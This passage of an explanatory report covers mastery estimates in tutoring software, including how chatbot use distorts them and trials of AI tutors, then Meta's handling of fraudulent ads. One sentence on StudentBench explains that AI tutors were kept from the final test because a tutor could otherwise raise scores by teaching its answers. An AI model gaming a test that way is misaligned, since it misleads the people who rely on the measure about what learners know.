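The pupil may also have learned the skill from that question, so the estimate rises to Q + (1 − Q)T, which becomes P for the next question. Practice continues until P passes the mastery threshold, typically 0.95 (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*).

Suppose a pupil is learning to add fractions, with a prior of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. The first correct answer raises the estimate of mastery to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.69. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a guess rate of 0.5.

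| Correct answers in a row | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.2 | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

When the software assumes a guess rate of 0.2, a pupil moves on after three correct answers. But if hints let pupils who don't know the skill get half the questions right, the estimate after three correct answers should be only 0.81. Nearly one in five of the pupils who move on would then not know the skill, compared with about one in fifty according to the software's estimate. With the guess rate set to 0.5, pupils would need six correct answers in a row to reach the threshold.

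The practice records would show only a slight sign of this. The software predicts that pupils who have just passed will get 89% of further questions right. They would actually get 82% right with hints and 77% right on a test without hints.

In this model, 0.95 means an estimated 95% probability that the pupil knows the skill, but a parent might misread it as meaning that the pupil knows 95% of the material. Pelánek, in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, argues that the usual criteria do not separate how much a pupil knows from how certain the estimate is, and proposes a model that does.

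### Do the estimates describe real pupils?

One long-running worry is that the data can't determine the four probabilities. In *Identifiability* (2007), Joseph Beck and Kai-min Chang pointed out that different sets of values can fit the same curve of pupils' performance. If no pupil in the fractions example knew the skill at the start and the guess rate were 0.41, the average share of correct answers would be the same as before at every question, but the software would give very different estimates of which pupils know the skill.

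*The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) shows that the model is identifiable under mild conditions. Averages discard information contained in each pupil's sequence of answers. With the original values, a pupil who gets the first question right has a 68% chance of getting the second right, compared with 46% with the alternative values. Researchers with enough data on individual pupils can therefore tell the two sets of values apart. *StanBKT* (2026), which describes a software package for fitting the model, still lists identifiability among the model's well-known problems.

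Doroudi and Brunskill think the more serious problem is that the best-fitting values can contradict the model's assumptions. In their 2019 paper, they simulated pupils who improve gradually with practice, then fitted the model, which assumes learning happens all at once. The fitted slip rates were between 41% and 45%, meaning that a pupil who supposedly knew the skill would still answer more than 40% of questions wrong. When estimated mastery reached the 0.95 threshold, slow learners were answering only 45% to 49% of questions correctly and fast learners 56% to 60%. Real pupils may not learn this way either, but the simulation shows that reaching the threshold guarantees little when the model is wrong.

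Slow learners also do worse when the software uses one learning rate for everybody, even if they learn in the way the model assumes. In another simulation, 5.5% of slow learners moved on without knowing the skill, compared with 0.3% of fast learners. Under a simpler rule, which requires three correct answers in a row, the figures were 10.3% and 0.9%. Requiring five in a row cut the figure for slow learners to 0.4%, but pupils who had already learned the skill then did about ten unnecessary questions instead of about four.

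Corbett and Anderson had seen the same pattern in real pupils when they introduced the method. Weaker pupils got more practice than stronger ones, but still too little, and did worse on the test than the model predicted. A stricter rule for mastery helps but may not remove the difference. Khan Academy, a free online teaching service, once required ten correct answers in a row. Doroudi and Brunskill cite a finding that pupils who took longer to meet this requirement were still more likely to get the next question wrong.

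An operator with limited time may do better to improve the data and the threshold than to look for a more sophisticated model. In *Analysis and design of mastery learning criteria*, Pelánek and Řihák compared mastery criteria on simulated and real data. They found that the choice of data and the threshold mattered more than the modelling technique, and they recommended a simple moving average that gives recent answers more weight. In the fractions example, recording whether the pupil used a hint would correct the estimate more than refining the formula in any way.

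### Too much practice and too little progress

Errors in the other direction waste pupils' time. In LearnLab's *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment*, Hao Cen, Kenneth Koedinger and Brian Junker examined records from the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program widely used in American schools. Pupils began with an error rate of about 12% on the area of a rectangle, and 18 rounds of practice lowered it only to 8%. On the area of a trapezium, they began at 76% and were still at 40% after six rounds, the most that anyone received.

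The researchers adjusted the program's settings and compared the new version with the old one. Pupils using the new version spent about 22 minutes (12%) less on the material, and their scores did not differ significantly from the other group's on an immediate test or on another two weeks later. This is reasonable evidence that some of the practice was unnecessary. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups learned the same amount, and Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues note in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (2025) that the group with less practice scored slightly lower on the delayed test.

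Some pupils never reach the threshold. Beck and Yue Gong called this "wheel-spinning", after a car stuck in mud, and applied the term to any pupil who attempts ten questions on a skill without mastering it. They counted each pupil's work on each skill as one case, and found wheel-spinning in 31% of the cases they examined in an algebra version of Cognitive Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments, a free American homework program.

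Ten questions is a fairly early cut-off. With the probabilities in the fractions example, 24% of pupils would still not know the skill after ten questions, although most of them would learn it eventually. In the model, every further question offers the same chance of learning, so there is never a reason to stop. But a pupil who lacks an earlier skill may be unable to learn the new one from more of the same questions and may need a teacher.

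Operators can find wheel-spinning in their existing records, without a separate test, and can set rules to limit it. ALEKS, a mathematics and science program owned by McGraw Hill, suggests a different topic after five wrong answers in a row. ASSISTments limits practice on one skill to ten attempts a day.

### Hints, guesses and chatbots

Students can also raise their estimated mastery without learning. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* describes students who ask for help quickly and repeatedly until the program gives them the answer. In the tutoring systems researchers had studied, 10% to 40% of students did this or something similar at least some of the time.

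*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) found that pupils who often gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than pupils who never did, even after controlling for prior knowledge. Gaming was much more strongly associated with poor learning than any other kind of off-task behaviour. The study doesn't establish that gaming caused the lower scores. A pupil who has given up on the subject may both game the program and learn little, and the researchers suggest learned helplessness as one explanation.

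Teaching software can partly avoid overestimating mastery by counting a question as wrong whenever the pupil asks for help, as ASSISTments does in its mastery exercises. But if the pupil gets help outside the program, for example by pasting a word problem into a chatbot and copying the answer back, the program records a correct answer without a hint.

In the fractions example, pupils who know the skill answer correctly 90% of the time. If a chatbot lets pupils who don't know it do the same, a correct answer no longer helps distinguish the two groups. Three correct answers would then raise the estimate only to 0.49, and even that assumes that pupils learn as much from each question with the chatbot as they would by working it out themselves.

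*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ALEKS data to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high schools and 9% in middle schools, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

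The researchers then looked at a placement test that colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and some at home. Over the same period, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If students had previously answered 60% of word problems correctly, that share would become about 53% under supervision and 74% without it. An operator who saw only the unsupervised answers would conclude that students were learning more.

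The estimated fall under supervision is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%), and nobody observed which students used a chatbot. The learning times and test results also come from different groups of students. Still, few explanations other than chatbot use would account for scores rising at home and falling under supervision on the same kind of problem. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which has little to gain from showing that its own mastery estimates have become less reliable. As AI agents get better at operating a browser, they will be able to do the graph problems too, which will make the comparison harder to repeat.

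### Testing mastered skills again after a delay

The most direct way to check an estimate of mastery is to test the pupil again later. ASSISTments began doing this automatically in September 2012, using a system described in *Theory and Practice* (Xiong, 2017). The program counts a skill as mastered when a pupil answers three questions in a row correctly. Seven days later it sets a short test on the same skill. If the pupil passes, further tests follow after another two weeks, then another month, then another two months. A pupil who fails gets more practice and another test after the same delay. Over 35,000 pupils used the system in its first four years.

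For the individual pupil, these retests complete all three parts of monitoring, because a failed test sends the pupil back to practise.

In autumn 2013, Xiong and colleagues randomly assigned 672 pupils to take a first retest after 1, 4, 7 or 14 days. The table gives the share of retests that pupils passed, grouped by how many questions they had needed to master the skill.

| Questions needed for mastery | After 1 day | After 4 days | After 7 days | After 14 days |
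|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| 5–7 | 77.9% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| More than 7 | 67.5% | 62.8% | 59.6% | 54.8% |

Overall, pupils failed about 20% of retests after one day and 24% after two weeks, so most of the failures had little to do with gradual forgetting over the fortnight. Some were careless slips, and in others the pupil had probably never learned the skill or had lost it overnight. Pupils who had needed more than seven questions failed 45% of retests after two weeks. This fits the simulations in which simple rules pass slow learners too early.

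Pupils completed only about 40% of the retests on time. Pupils who took them on time tended to be more conscientious, so a school that looked only at their results would overestimate how much its pupils had learned.

ALEKS has far more data. Its regular progress tests include one question on a randomly chosen topic, and the answer doesn't count towards the pupil's result. From April 2023, the company also randomly assigned some topics a high mastery threshold and others a low one. Roughly, a pupil who makes no mistakes needs three correct answers in a row to reach the high threshold and two to reach the low one.

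Matayoshi and colleagues analysed 1.4 million of these random questions on topics that the software had counted as mastered. Pupils answered about 63% correctly after the high threshold and 61% after the low one. With the low threshold, the rate was as low as 53% for topics that pupils had begun by reading an explanation. If slips and guesses were as common as in the fractions example, an overall rate of 62% would mean that pupils still knew about 60% of the mastered topics.

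The higher threshold improved retention, but mostly by less than two percentage points, and the advantage shrank with time. Pupils also took longer to reach it, at 6.6 minutes per topic on average compared with 5.1. By a rough calculation, a pupil would later remember about 4.5 topics from an hour of work under the higher threshold and about 5.8 under the lower one. The better threshold depends on whether the school wants pupils to remember each topic reliably or to remember as many topics as possible. Reliability matters more for a topic that later ones build on.

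It is less certain that retests make pupils learn more. Xiong and colleagues ran a six-week trial with 111 algebra pupils in New Jersey. Scores rose by 12.8 percentage points among pupils who had retests and extra practice on five skills, and by 4.9 points among those who had only the homework. ASSISTments' *Students Retain Math Skill Mastery Through Reassessment and Relearning* also reports better performance on retested skills in a randomised trial. But *Effectiveness of the Automatic Reassessment and Relearning System*, a ten-week study of 50 geometry students, did not demonstrate a benefit. These studies are small, and pupils with retests also practised more, so it isn't clear how much of any gain comes from the retests.

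A later version of the system gave slow learners their first retest sooner. Pupils passed 83% of tests in a later round, compared with 77% under the old schedule the previous summer. However, they reached that round for only 14% of their assignments, down from 19%, and slower learners had to pass more tests to get there. The higher pass rate may therefore partly reflect which pupils reached that round.

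### Trials in schools

Retests show whether pupils remember what the software taught. Researchers need a control group to find out whether pupils learn more than they would have without the software.

John Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND ran the largest trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra and published it in 2014 as *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*. They matched 147 American schools in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt the program for two years. In the first year it made no significant difference. In the second, high-school pupils in the chosen schools scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher on an algebra test, enough to move an average pupil up by about eight percentile points. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. RAND estimated the extra cost at about $70 per pupil.

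Evaluators running a one-year trial would have concluded that the program didn't work. The most likely explanation for the delay is that teachers needed time to fit the software into their lessons. If so, its effect depended on something that mastery estimates don't measure.

The main ASSISTments trial covered about 2,850 pupils in 43 schools in Maine. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues reported in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (2016) that a year of homework with the free program raised scores on a standardised test by 0.18 standard deviations. A paper by the program's developers, *ASSISTments Efficacy Trial*, describes this as nearly doubling what pupils learned in a year. Both can be right because pupils of that age gain only a fraction of a standard deviation in an ordinary year. Maine already gave these pupils laptops, so the result may not apply to schools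 where pupils lack a computer at home.

A replication in North Carolina, led by Mingyu Feng, covered 63 schools. The pandemic closed them before the planned test in spring 2020, but a year later pupils from the schools with ASSISTments scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the state mathematics test. This effect is smaller than the one in Maine, but it is a better measure of lasting learning because pupils took the test a year after using the program. It is also respectable for education research. It matches the median effect across 747 randomised trials with standardised tests, according to a review by Matthew Kraft that *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses as a benchmark.

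These trials count every pupil in the chosen schools, including those who hardly used the software. Companies often report results only for pupils who used their product as recommended. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt argued that this group is often about 5% of pupils, and that they tend to be pupils who would have done well anyway. Comparing them with other pupils has the same flaw as comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't.

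Suppose the 5% of pupils who use a product regularly gain 0.3 standard deviations and the rest gain nothing. The company can truthfully report a large benefit for regular users, but the average pupil gains only 0.015. By the rule platforms use to plan their tests, a trial would need about 71,000 pupils in each group to detect a gain that small, and more if it assigned whole schools to groups instead of individual pupils. A smaller trial would probably detect no effect, and both the company and its critics could claim that the evidence supported them.

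Defenders of the software reply that low use reflects how schools introduce it. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* by offering randomly chosen teachers weekly coaching on how to use Khan Academy. The offer raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.12 to 0.22 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated in classes that practised for at least 35 minutes a week. The overall gain is good evidence that the software combined with coaching raises scores. The result for the classes that practised most is weaker evidence, because their teachers probably differed from the others in other ways. Schools that buy the software without the coaching shouldn't expect the same benefit.

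### AI tutors and later tests

Chatbots have made practice scores an even less reliable guide to learning. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

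Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the tutor version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. A company that tuned its product for practice scores would have counted both versions as successes, even though the ordinary chatbot harmed pupils' ability to work alone and the tutor made no detectable difference to it. The pupils did not notice the harm, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed it.

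Several trials in 2026 found that AI helped students learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a proctored experiment in which a single study session without AI raised test scores by about 1 standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly 0.25 standard deviations more. A smaller gain from AI remained a week later. The gain lasted when students used AI like a tutor but faded when it did the writing for them. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the immediate result, so the later result is more convincing.

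*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured results mostly with supervised paper exams. Classes whose instructors had designed their own AI tools improved on their past results by 0.32 standard deviations more than control classes did. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the benefit could be small or very large.

In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils who revised for science exams with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. About 31% of pupils who took the first test did not take the last one, and more dropped out of the control group than the Medly group. The true effect is larger than 0.33 if the control group lost mainly weaker pupils, and smaller if it lost mainly stronger ones.

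*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study, and found equivalent gains. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so they could still have differed moderately. The researchers never gave the AI tutors access to the final test and told them not to speculate about its content. Otherwise a tutor could have raised scores by teaching the answers to particular questions, and the test would have become part of the proxy.

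The trials' results are consistent if the benefit depends on whether students do the thinking themselves. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey would solve a problem for any pupil who asked, while the tutor version avoided most of the harm by giving hints instead. The university tools came from instructors who presumably wanted their students to do the work. The models also improved greatly between Bastani and colleagues' experiment and the 2026 trials, so better explanations may account for some of the difference. Either way, the researchers could tell helpful tools from harmful ones only because they later tested students without AI.

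### Compared with feeds and ads

Teaching software can collect far more evidence about its goal than a feed or an ad auction can. The ALEKS placement test chooses one question in 30 at random, without using the software's estimates. ALEKS therefore gets more than 300 times as many checks per question as Kuaishou gets per view from its survey. To detect a two-point difference in retention between two mastery thresholds, ALEKS needs about 9,400 retests for each threshold, a tiny fraction of the number of people an advertiser needs to measure a campaign's return.

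Teaching software also optimises less strongly than automated feeds do. Most of these programs choose exercises from a fixed bank and decide when to stop. ALEKS spent 20 months comparing two thresholds, and an automated feed could run thousands of experiments in that time.

Good monitoring is therefore possible, but independent trials take years and few products have had one. RAND published its results for Cognitive Tutor several years after the pupils took their tests, and the developer has since replaced the program with MATHia. A company's own comparisons also go out of date. The effect of the higher threshold in ALEKS faded more slowly in the randomised experiment than in an earlier study, and Matayoshi and colleagues suggest that changes to the program between the two studies may be one reason. A school that relies on an old trial assumes that later changes to the program did no harm.

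Schools also have less power to act on what they find. A school can set its own test two months after students finish a topic, but only the company can change the mastery threshold. If the results are poor, the school can use the software differently or stop paying for it.

Unsupervised correct answers in ALEKS became a worse proxy for what students knew after ChatGPT appeared, even though McGraw Hill was optimising only weakly and added no AI tutoring or new hints. This was apparently because students had gained a much more powerful way to produce correct answers. A company that checked its proxy only when it updated its own software would have had no reason to look for this change.

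## Company documents on fraudulent advertising at Meta

Platforms lose revenue when they remove fraudulent ads, and they rarely publish how much they are willing to lose. Meta specified an amount in internal documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles, which draw on four years of material from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams, among others.

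The public has seen only what the leaker passed on and reporters chose to quote. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that the documents "present a selective view" of how the company deals with fraud. Outsiders can't easily judge whether he is right, since a memo that somebody later overruled may look like company policy. The documents are therefore better evidence of what staff measured and proposed than of everything Meta did. In its replies, Meta has mostly disputed what the figures mean, not whether the documents are genuine.

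### The ad system and the checks on it

| | Ad delivery system | Checks on fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads shown a day | About 100,000 valid user reports a week of fraudsters sending messages, 96% of them ignored or wrongly rejected (2023) |
| Response to a signal | Likely to show more scam ads to people who click on them | Bans an advertiser only at 95% certainty of fraud |
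| Share of revenue | A projected 10.1% in 2024 from scams and banned goods | Enforcement may cost at most 0.15% (first half of 2025) |

The projected 10.1% comes to about $16 billion and includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (The Media Leader, 2026) reports a lower figure from Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, who said in February 2026 that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, or about $5 billion to $7 billion. In the leaked documents, staff estimated that "higher risk" ads, which show clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, so the two sides disagree less about outright scams than the headline figures suggest.

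The delivery system treats a click as a sign of interest, so a person who clicks on an ad for a fake investment is more likely to be shown another. Meta's Advantage+ software can also make a scam more persuasive. In November 2025 Horwitz placed test ads that asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. The software proposed ten variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income. Horwitz declined them, and the original ads reached more than 20,000 people. The test shows that software built to raise response rates will do so for a fraudulent offer unless something else stops it. It was too small to show how often this happens, and Horwitz used agency accounts that get extra protection from Meta's filters.

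The 96% figure covers reports of fraudsters' messages, so it is weak evidence of how Meta handled reports of scam ads. It does show how weak the follow-up was in 2023, when layoffs had affected enforcement and managers told safety staff to limit their use of computing power. The team said it hoped to dismiss no more than 75% of valid reports in future. Stone said Meta has since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

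Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions whether this is worth celebrating when the company fails to act on so many valid reports. People who learn that reporting achieves nothing may stop doing it, and people can't report scams they don't recognise. The number of ads removed, which Meta put at more than 134 million in 2025 up to early November, is also hard to interpret, because an ad removed after a million views counts the same as one that nobody saw. Human checks on a random sample of the ads people see would be better evidence.

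### What a 95% threshold implies

Suppose that leaving a fraudster active costs M and banning an honest advertiser costs W. If the probability of fraud is p, a ban is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + M).

A threshold of 0.95 makes W equal to 19M, so if banning is the only remedy, the rule treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. Of 1,000 advertisers whom the software correctly rates as 90% likely to be committing fraud, 900 are doing so, and all 1,000 may keep advertising.

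The right ratio depends on whose losses count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongful ban costs Meta $1,900 in lost business. A missed fraudster costs it $600 in complaints and legal risk but pays it $500 for ads, a net cost of $100. The best threshold for the company is then 95%. If the fraudster also takes $5,000 from users, and the calculation uses that loss in place of Meta's net cost, the threshold drops to 28%. A mistaken ban may also badly hurt a small shop that depends on Facebook, and adding $5,000 to the cost of a wrongful ban for this raises the threshold to 58%. A 95% rule can therefore make sense for a company and still be far too lenient when other people's losses are counted.

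Meta was even more lenient with large customers. According to a 2024 document, reviewers had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active. Wrongly banning a big spender does more harm than wrongly banning a small one, and so does failing to ban a fraudulent big spender, because its ads reach more people. If both harms grow in proportion to spending, the best threshold for a ban is the same for large and small advertisers.

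The threshold matters only for conduct that Meta's policies prohibit. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Even a perfectly accurate classifier trained on those policies would have left these scams up.

### Penalty bids

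In 2024 Meta began making advertisers pay more to win an ad auction if its software suspects them of fraud, but not strongly enough to ban them. If this "penalty bid" prevents half of the harm a fraudster would do and costs honest advertisers nothing, a ban would prevent only the other half. The 95% threshold for bans then implies that a wrongful ban is 9.5 times as bad as a missed fraudster. A high threshold becomes more reasonable as the penalty prevents more harm.

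How much it prevents depends on its size. Suppose a suspected scammer's bid is worth 50 cents in the auction and the two highest bids from honest advertisers are worth 40 and 30 cents. The winner pays the minimum needed to win.

| Meta's action | Ad shown | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scam | 40 cents |
| Deducts 5 cents from the scammer's bid | Scam | 45 cents |
| Deducts 15 cents | Honest | 35 cents |
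| Bans the scammer | Honest | 30 cents |

A small penalty earns Meta more money from the same scam, while a larger one removes it and costs Meta 5 cents. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, calls this a two-sided incentive, because the scammer's penalty is Meta's profit. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If those results are right, at least some of the penalties were large enough to push scams out. Meta could avoid the conflict by not keeping the extra money. Uren supports a proposal from Rob Leathern, a former Facebook product director, to make platforms give up what they earn from scam ads, perhaps to anti-scam charities.

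Penalties probably also change which scams survive. A fraudster who takes $5,000 from each victim can afford to pay more for ads than one who sells a fake handbag for $50, so losses may fall by a smaller percentage than the number of scam ads does.

Charging an advertiser more as a penalty is hard to defend when Meta already knows that most of the advertiser's ads break the rules. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, violated its policy on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the advertiser more, and says it later cut ties.

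### The revenue guardrail

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and also counted legitimate ads blocked by mistake towards the limit. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager's message suggests that staff treated it as an instruction.

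Uren compares the $135 million cap with the $16 billion in revenue from violating ads, but the cap covers six months and the revenue figure covers a full year. At the 10.1% rate, violating ads would have earned about $9.1 billion in those six months, so the cap equals 1.5% of that revenue. If only real scams are counted, using Amin's figure, the cap equals 4–5% of the revenue from them.

The cap may also have allowed more enforcement than these percentages suggest, because another ad replaces each one Meta removes. In the auction example, banning the scammer costs Meta 10 of the 40 cents it would have earned. If that were typical and the cap applied to net losses, the team could have removed ads worth about $540 million, or 6% of the violating revenue. Reuters does not report how the team calculated its losses.

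Even on this generous reading, the cap fits poorly with Meta's targets. Executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from violating ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. If replacement ads recovered three quarters of the lost revenue, the 2025 reduction would cost about 0.7% of revenue, nearly five times the cap. Other teams could have contributed to the reduction, and the cap may have risen later in the year. Still, a cap on lost revenue limits the team most when fraud is most widespread, because removing the fraud would then lose more revenue.

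This limit restricted how far Meta acted on its measurements. Meta had estimated the scale of the problem and set targets for reducing it, so poor measurement doesn't explain the limit. In a November 2024 document, staff noted that ads with "higher legal risk" earned $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. According to the same document, the leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy and said that Meta had made the 10.1% estimate to validate planned spending on enforcement, which then went ahead.

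### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. They spent $18.4 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The company set up a dedicated anti-fraud team, and the share fell to 9% during the second half of the year. According to a late 2024 document, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

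This works as a natural experiment because Meta both introduced and withdrew the extra enforcement. A fall alone could have been a coincidence, but the share fell while the team was working and regained seven of the ten lost points after it stopped. Enforcement most likely kept fraud down only while it continued. Banned advertisers can easily return with new accounts, so the work has to be repeated, unlike a fix to a faulty formula in a ranking model.

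Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. That may be true, but the intent behind the decision doesn't change what happened to the ads.

Several other changes could account for part of the rebound:

- Meta lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies at about the same time. In 2024 half of the $240 million a year from newly verified agencies broke its rules. That is $120 million, or only about 0.7% of Chinese revenue, and Stone says that Meta restored the freeze late that year.
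- Meta shelved other anti-scam measures that had worked in internal tests, so the loss of the team was not the only cut in enforcement.
- Honest advertisers may have spent less. In July 2024 the retailers Shein and Temu were spending $17 million a day, about a third of Chinese revenue at that rate. If they had halved their budgets, the violating share would have risen from 9% to about 11% without a single extra scam.
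- The season matters. Staff noticed that scams fell worldwide during China's October holiday, which came in the middle of the crackdown.
- Fraud was growing across the internet, and Reuters gives no comparable figures for advertisers elsewhere over the same months.

The first, third and fourth of these probably can't explain a rise of seven points, even together. Separating the team's effect from that of the shelved measures would take more detailed records, but the team and the measures were both forms of enforcement that Meta withdrew.

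Cutting the violating share by ten points would have cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of its total revenue. Under the later 0.15% cap, Meta could have made that cut only if other ads had replaced about 87% of the lost money. In February 2025 managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and decided to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of focusing resources on the highest-risk harms.

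Revenue influenced individual decisions, as in a case from May 2025. Staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of violating ads in a month, and that more than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection. If Meta's filters flag an ad from a protected account, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing the accounts behind $2.8 million of the monthly spending, and expected that money to return through other accounts. Meta says the figures were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

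### How regulators checked the ads

Regulators have much less data than Meta. In Japan, officials judged the company's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta staff identified the celebrity names and other keywords that people searched for to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. After a few months, they reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator publicly noted the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the identity checks that Meta had feared.

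Stone said the deletions weren't misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. The deletions did protect some people. But if, for example, the regulators' keywords found 5% of scam ads, deleting those ads would clear the search results and leave the other 95% running. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, with the operator acting on the regulator's proxy. Staff wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", so hiding the ads from them was at least part of the purpose. A regulator could avoid the problem by checking a random sample of ads that Meta can't predict.

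Taiwan had more success because its penalties threatened Meta's profit. It required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over about a year. The second figure is larger partly because it covers only one type of fraud and reflects several measures, including the ministry's own software for scanning ads.

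Some of the fraud moved abroad. When Meta's system could not show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it showed them more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen, so scam ads fell by less worldwide than in Taiwan. The extra ads abroad also recovered much of Meta's lost revenue. Verification everywhere would prevent the fraud from moving, but Meta estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to introduce and that lost ads could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Staff planned to announce such a policy in the first half of 2025, but the leadership later cancelled it.

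### Verification and litigation in 2026

Meta has since extended verification, and verified advertisers' share of its ad revenue rose from 55% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports a target of 90% by the end of 2026, with the rest coming from businesses that Meta considers low-risk. Scams worth 3–4% of revenue could fit entirely within that unverified 10%, so how Meta decides which businesses are low-risk will matter a great deal. Verification can also fail. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudsters used AI to produce false identity documents.

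The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the county wants civil penalties, restitution and a court order to change Meta's conduct. Meta disputes the county's claims and plans to fight the case, Mountain View Voice reports. Rhode Island followed in October and was the first US state to sue over scam ads, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The suits repeat figures that Reuters published, so they do not independently confirm those figures.

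Private plaintiffs have had difficulty suing Meta over scams on its platforms. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook, finding that federal securities law barred the state claims. In another case, over fake ads that used real financial advisers' faces, Meta relies on Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). A class action from September 2026 alleges that Meta itself helped to create, place and target fraudulent crypto ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). Courts may therefore have to decide whether a platform shares responsibility for an ad that its software has improved.

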